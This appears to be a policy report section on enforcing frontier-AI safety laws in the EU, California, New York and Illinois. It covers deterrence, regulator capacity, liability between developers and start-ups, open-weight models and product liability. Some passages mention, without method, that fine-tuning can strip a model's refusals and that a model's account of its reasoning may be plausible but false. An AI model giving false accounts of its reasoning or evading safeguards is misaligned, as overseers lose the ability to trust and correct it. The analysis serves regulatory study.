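A fine deters a company only if the company expects someone to discover the violation. Suppose the developer could save $10 million by skipping its tests for help with biological weapons. In California, the saving is ten times the maximum penalty for one violation, so the penalty would be too small even if discovery were certain. In the EU, the maximum fine of $1.5 billion would outweigh the saving if the chance of discovery and punishment were above 1 in 150. If the Commission imposed only a tenth of that, the chance would have to be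 above 1 in 15. Doubling the chance of discovery therefore deters as much as doubling the fine. Unlike a larger fine, it also helps officials find a missing test early enough to demand it before anyone misuses the model.

California's officials have no power to inspect a developer, so they depend largely on what the company sends them and on its employees, who may well be the only people outside management who know that a test never took place. CSIS describes whistleblower protections as cheap and highly effective, and considers New York's decision to remove them from the RAISE Act a missed opportunity.

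Illinois will have a better chance of finding out because it will require yearly audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies these as the first that any state has required. The Illinois Attorney General, who can sue, will also receive incident reports directly, according to *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (Illinois Senate Republicans, 2026). In New York, the new office only has to consider passing a report on to the Attorney General, under the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Legislature).

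The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model and test it, but it needs staff with the skills to do so. Gardhouse and colleagues report that it had 125 staff in late 2025, including lawyers, economists and people who promote AI research. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. METR, a private organisation that mostly tests the risks of AI agents, had 30 staff.

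Pay is a large part of the difficulty. Gardhouse and colleagues compare basic salaries for senior technical staff:

- The AI Office pays $52,000 to $109,000.
- Britain's AI Security Institute pays $126,000 to $175,000.
- Leading AI companies pay $241,000 to $422,000 in their European offices, and more for some roles.

It is also unclear where the AI Office would get the computing power for large evaluations, while the British institute has priority access to national supercomputers. The EU can demand access to a model but may have too few testers to examine it, whereas Britain's testers are well equipped but cannot demand access. The staffing figures date from before the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, so the shortage may have eased.

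A regulator that discovers a failure may still treat the company leniently. Reed and colleagues find that British regulators' policies often state or imply that a company that followed official guidance need only fix the failure. They add that good internal procedures reduce risk but don't eliminate it, so a severe penalty for an isolated failure is hard to justify. This leniency is sensible for a bank that mishandles one customer's data, but not for a developer whose model has helped someone make a weapon.

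### How responsibility gets lost between companies

Authorities must also identify who is at fault before they can impose a penalty. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many-hands problem" with AI agents, in which no company has a complete view of the risks or full responsibility for them. This problem could arise with the laboratory assistant in four ways.

The start-up cannot check what the developer tells it. If the developer states that its model refuses dangerous questions about biology, the start-up can try a few, but it cannot see the training data or the full test results, and it probably has no one who could judge whether a borderline answer would help to make a weapon. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's disclosure rules for model developers are too general for the companies that must oversee agents. Asking the model would not help much either, because Reed and colleagues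 point out that a model's account of its reasoning may be plausible but false.

The developer cannot see much of what happens downstream. It receives requests from the start-up's software, many of them about ordinary experiments, but it may not know which requests come from the same person, whether that person works in a laboratory, or what the assistant has found in other databases. The start-up could connect these facts more easily. A developer can test its model with typical tools before release, but it cannot anticipate every way that thousands of customers will combine the model with other tools.

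Contracts can shift liability to the party least able to refuse it. A developer's standard terms might forbid work on weapons, make a start-up customer responsible for its users and require it to pay any claims that result from what they do. These terms would not remove the developer's own duties under the AI Act or SB 53, but they could leave a company with 20 employees owing far more than it could pay. They might also lead the developer's managers to think that someone else is handling the problem.

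The European Commission is trying to limit one version of this practice. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, its draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. For example, a company that advertised its chatbot to hospitals could no longer avoid the high-risk classification by forbidding medical use in its terms. But the rule covers only the listed high-risk uses, so it would not help with the laboratory assistant.

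It may also be hard to establish what caused the harm when an agent contains parts from several firms. The laboratory assistant might combine the developer's model with one firm's search tool, another firm's planning software and a supplier's ordering system. If the model gave an incomplete answer that became dangerous only after the search tool added a missing fact, each firm's records would show a fairly harmless step.

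Legal duties often depend on showing what caused a harm. Gardhouse and colleagues note that companies must report a serious incident in the EU once they can establish a causal link to their model or system, which may take a long time if the evidence is spread among four firms. The makers of an agent's tools are usually neither model providers nor system providers under the AI Act, so the Act relies mainly on contracts to make them cooperate. AGORA's copy of SB 53 excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. A developer could therefore argue that the other software, such as a search tool, made the material contribution.

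A regulator's powers can also cover one service but not a related one. Reed and colleagues give the example of Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, which investigated illegal AI-generated images on the social network X. Ofcom could examine whether X had reduced the risk of its users seeing such images, but not how the separate Grok service had created them.

Better records would help with several of these problems. A law could require each firm to log what its component received and did, using a shared reference number so that investigators could put the steps in order. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that one body, such as the AI Office, pool the information that companies already provide under the AI Act. But logs of every experiment would be commercially sensitive, and storing them in one place would attract thieves.

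### Open-weight models after release

Many of the developer's options depend on keeping the model on its own computers. It can block the user's account, retrain the model, add a filter or withdraw the model. If the start-up had instead downloaded an open-weight model, the developer would see none of the requests and could not correct the start-up's copy. Anyone with a copy could also remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it.

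The developer's duties have most of their effect before release. The developer has to assess the model assuming that people will remove its safeguards, and publishing it is practically irreversible. The EU and California both apply their rules on the most capable models to the decision to publish. Duties to monitor the model and respond to incidents are much weaker after release, because the developer can act only on what outsiders tell it.

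Existing laws mostly do not cover companies and individuals who modify these models, because few of them use enough computing power to reach the thresholds in the EU's guidelines or American state laws.

Earlier bills went further, according to CSIS. SB 1047 would have covered fine-tuned versions that cost at least $10 million in computing, and a draft of New York's act covered distilled models, which are trained on a larger model's answers, if they cost more than $5 million. Both thresholds would still have excluded most people who strip out safeguards, since doing so usually costs far less.

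A legislature could regulate conduct without setting a cost threshold. For example, it could forbid anyone to remove a model's safeguards against biological weapons and then distribute the altered model. The rule would need to exempt researchers who remove safeguards to test a model, and perhaps require them to keep the altered copy secure. It could deter companies and people who publish under their own names, but it would do little against anonymous uploaders abroad.

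Sites that host models are easier to find. A law could require them to keep records of who uploads the most capable models, ask for safety test results before listing one, and remove altered versions when notified. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, hosting services are already expected to act when someone notifies them of illegal content. But an altered model is probably not illegal in itself under current law, so a host would often have no duty to remove it.

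Cloud companies could provide another check, because the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware that most people have to rent. The identity checks in SB 1047 covered customers training a large model, and a law could extend them to customers running one, though the cloud company would still not know what those customers were asking the model. For smaller models that run on an ordinary computer, society would have to rely on measures such as checking orders for synthetic DNA.

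### Civil liability in the EU

Victims who have a right to sue can act even if no regulator has noticed a problem. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the AI Act gives individuals no such right, so victims have to rely on other laws.

The most important of these is the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

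Suppose a new version of the laboratory assistant goes on sale in January 2027 and helps someone carry out an attack. A victim could sue the start-up as the product's manufacturer and the model's developer as the manufacturer of a component. If the court found both liable for €40 million and the start-up had only €2 million, the victim could collect the rest from the developer. If each company instead owed only the share matching its fault, as one reading of Colorado's law suggests for discrimination, the start-up's insolvency could leave the victim with a loss. The directive also bars companies from excluding their liability to the victim by contract, and the attacker's crime does not reduce what they owe.

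The directive partly solves the problem of missing information. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only need to show that a defect or causal link is likely. These rules could make breaches of the AI Act expensive even when no regulator has imposed a fine, but courts will have to decide which of the Act's duties count as safety rules.

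The claim could still fail. The victim would have to persuade a court that people are entitled to expect a laboratory assistant to refuse such help, and no court has yet ruled on a comparable case. In most countries, a company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence might work for an ability nobody had imagined, but it should be difficult to use for biological weapons, which the Code of Practice requires its signatories to test for.

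The directive also has limits that matter for extreme risks:

- It compensates people for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but does not compensate businesses or cover purely financial losses.
- It does not apply to free and open-source software that someone supplies outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who publishes an altered model would be exempt. A company that puts that model into a commercial product would be liable for the whole product.
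- It covers manufacturers, importers and some sellers, but not an organisation that merely uses a product. A university that gave the attacker an account would be liable only under national law, normally if it had been careless.

In September 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring negligence claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The Product Liability Directive does not cover some victims, such as a job applicant whom a hiring tool unfairly rejected or a business that loses money in a blackout. They therefore still depend on the differing laws of 27 countries.

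### Civil liability in the United States

Private individuals cannot collect the penalties in the state frontier laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations. California's law has no such express bar but gives only whistleblowers a right to sue.

Victims can still sue under ordinary state law, and New York's act states that it does not limit existing rights and remedies. A person injured in the attack could claim the developer was negligent. The developer would reply that the attacker independently decided to commit a crime, which can break the chain of causation unless the crime was foreseeable.

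Foreseeability is a serious obstacle in many AI cases. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system works. Help with biological weapons is unusual because SB 53 names it as a danger, and large developers must publish summaries of their assessments. A victim's lawyer could use such a summary to show that the developer knew of the risk.

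Victims could also claim that the assistant was a defective product, but American courts have not resolved whether such software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product-liability claims against the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot app her son had used before his suicide. The judge also allowed claims against Google as a component supplier. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case produced no final ruling on either question.

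Some legislators want to narrow this liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill separate from the audit law that Pritzker signed, would protect a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements, or through certain agreements with a federal agency.

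A liability shield would give developers certainty and a reason to publish. But it would excuse ordinary carelessness, including failing to fix a known weakness that a reasonable company would have fixed. Lawsuits are already a limited safeguard because no company could pay for the worst disasters, and a shield would also weaken them for smaller disasters that a company could pay for.

### The case for and against overlapping duties

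A law could require both the developer and the start-up to prevent the AI from helping with weapons. Suppose the developer's safeguards miss 10% of dangerous requests and the start-up's checks miss 20%. If the failures are independent, only 2% of dangerous requests get past both. The two companies are also likely to notice different things, since the developer can recognise a dangerous answer and the start-up can recognise a suspicious customer. Requiring both to report misuse would make it hard for either company to conceal it.

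The benefit shrinks if both companies use the same filter, because the same trick would defeat both checks. It also shrinks if each relies on the other. The start-up might cut its checks until they miss 60%, assuming the developer will catch the rest, and the developer might relax its own until they miss 15%. Together they would miss 9%, which is hardly better than the developer's original safeguards alone. Responsibility can become unclear even inside one company. According to Reed and colleagues, Ofcom found that many online services had not clearly identified who was responsible for their risk assessments.

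Repeating work can also be very expensive, because every customer would have to pay for biological tests that the developer could run once and probably better. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that some safeguards, such as stopping a model from producing prohibited content, work more reliably in the model than in each product built on it. Small firms might leave the market or buy complete products from the largest developers, which would concentrate the industry further.

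A company may also have to answer to several regulators for the same event. Reed and colleagues give the example of a financial firm that must obey its financial regulator, data-protection law and perhaps the rules for online platforms. For frontier developers, duplication is a less serious problem than one might expect from the number of laws. CSIS finds that American and European rules have converged on safety frameworks, risk assessments and measures to reduce risks, so a developer can reuse much of its work. California and New York also allow officials to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, although no such rule exists yet.

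Lawmakers can avoid much of the duplication by giving each company a different task. The developer could test the model for dangerous abilities and tell its customers about known failures. The start-up could verify its users' identities, keep logs and warn the developer about suspicious requests. A laboratory that bought the assistant could control who had an account and require a person to approve orders for dangerous materials. Each company would then have to answer for work it could do, and could not defend itself by pointing to another company's tests.

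Under this division, a company may still do its own task badly because it expects the next one to catch the mistake. A regulator could test for this by sending the same dangerous request to the model alone and then to the finished product, and recording which safeguard stopped it. If the start-up's product refused only because the model did, its own check added nothing.
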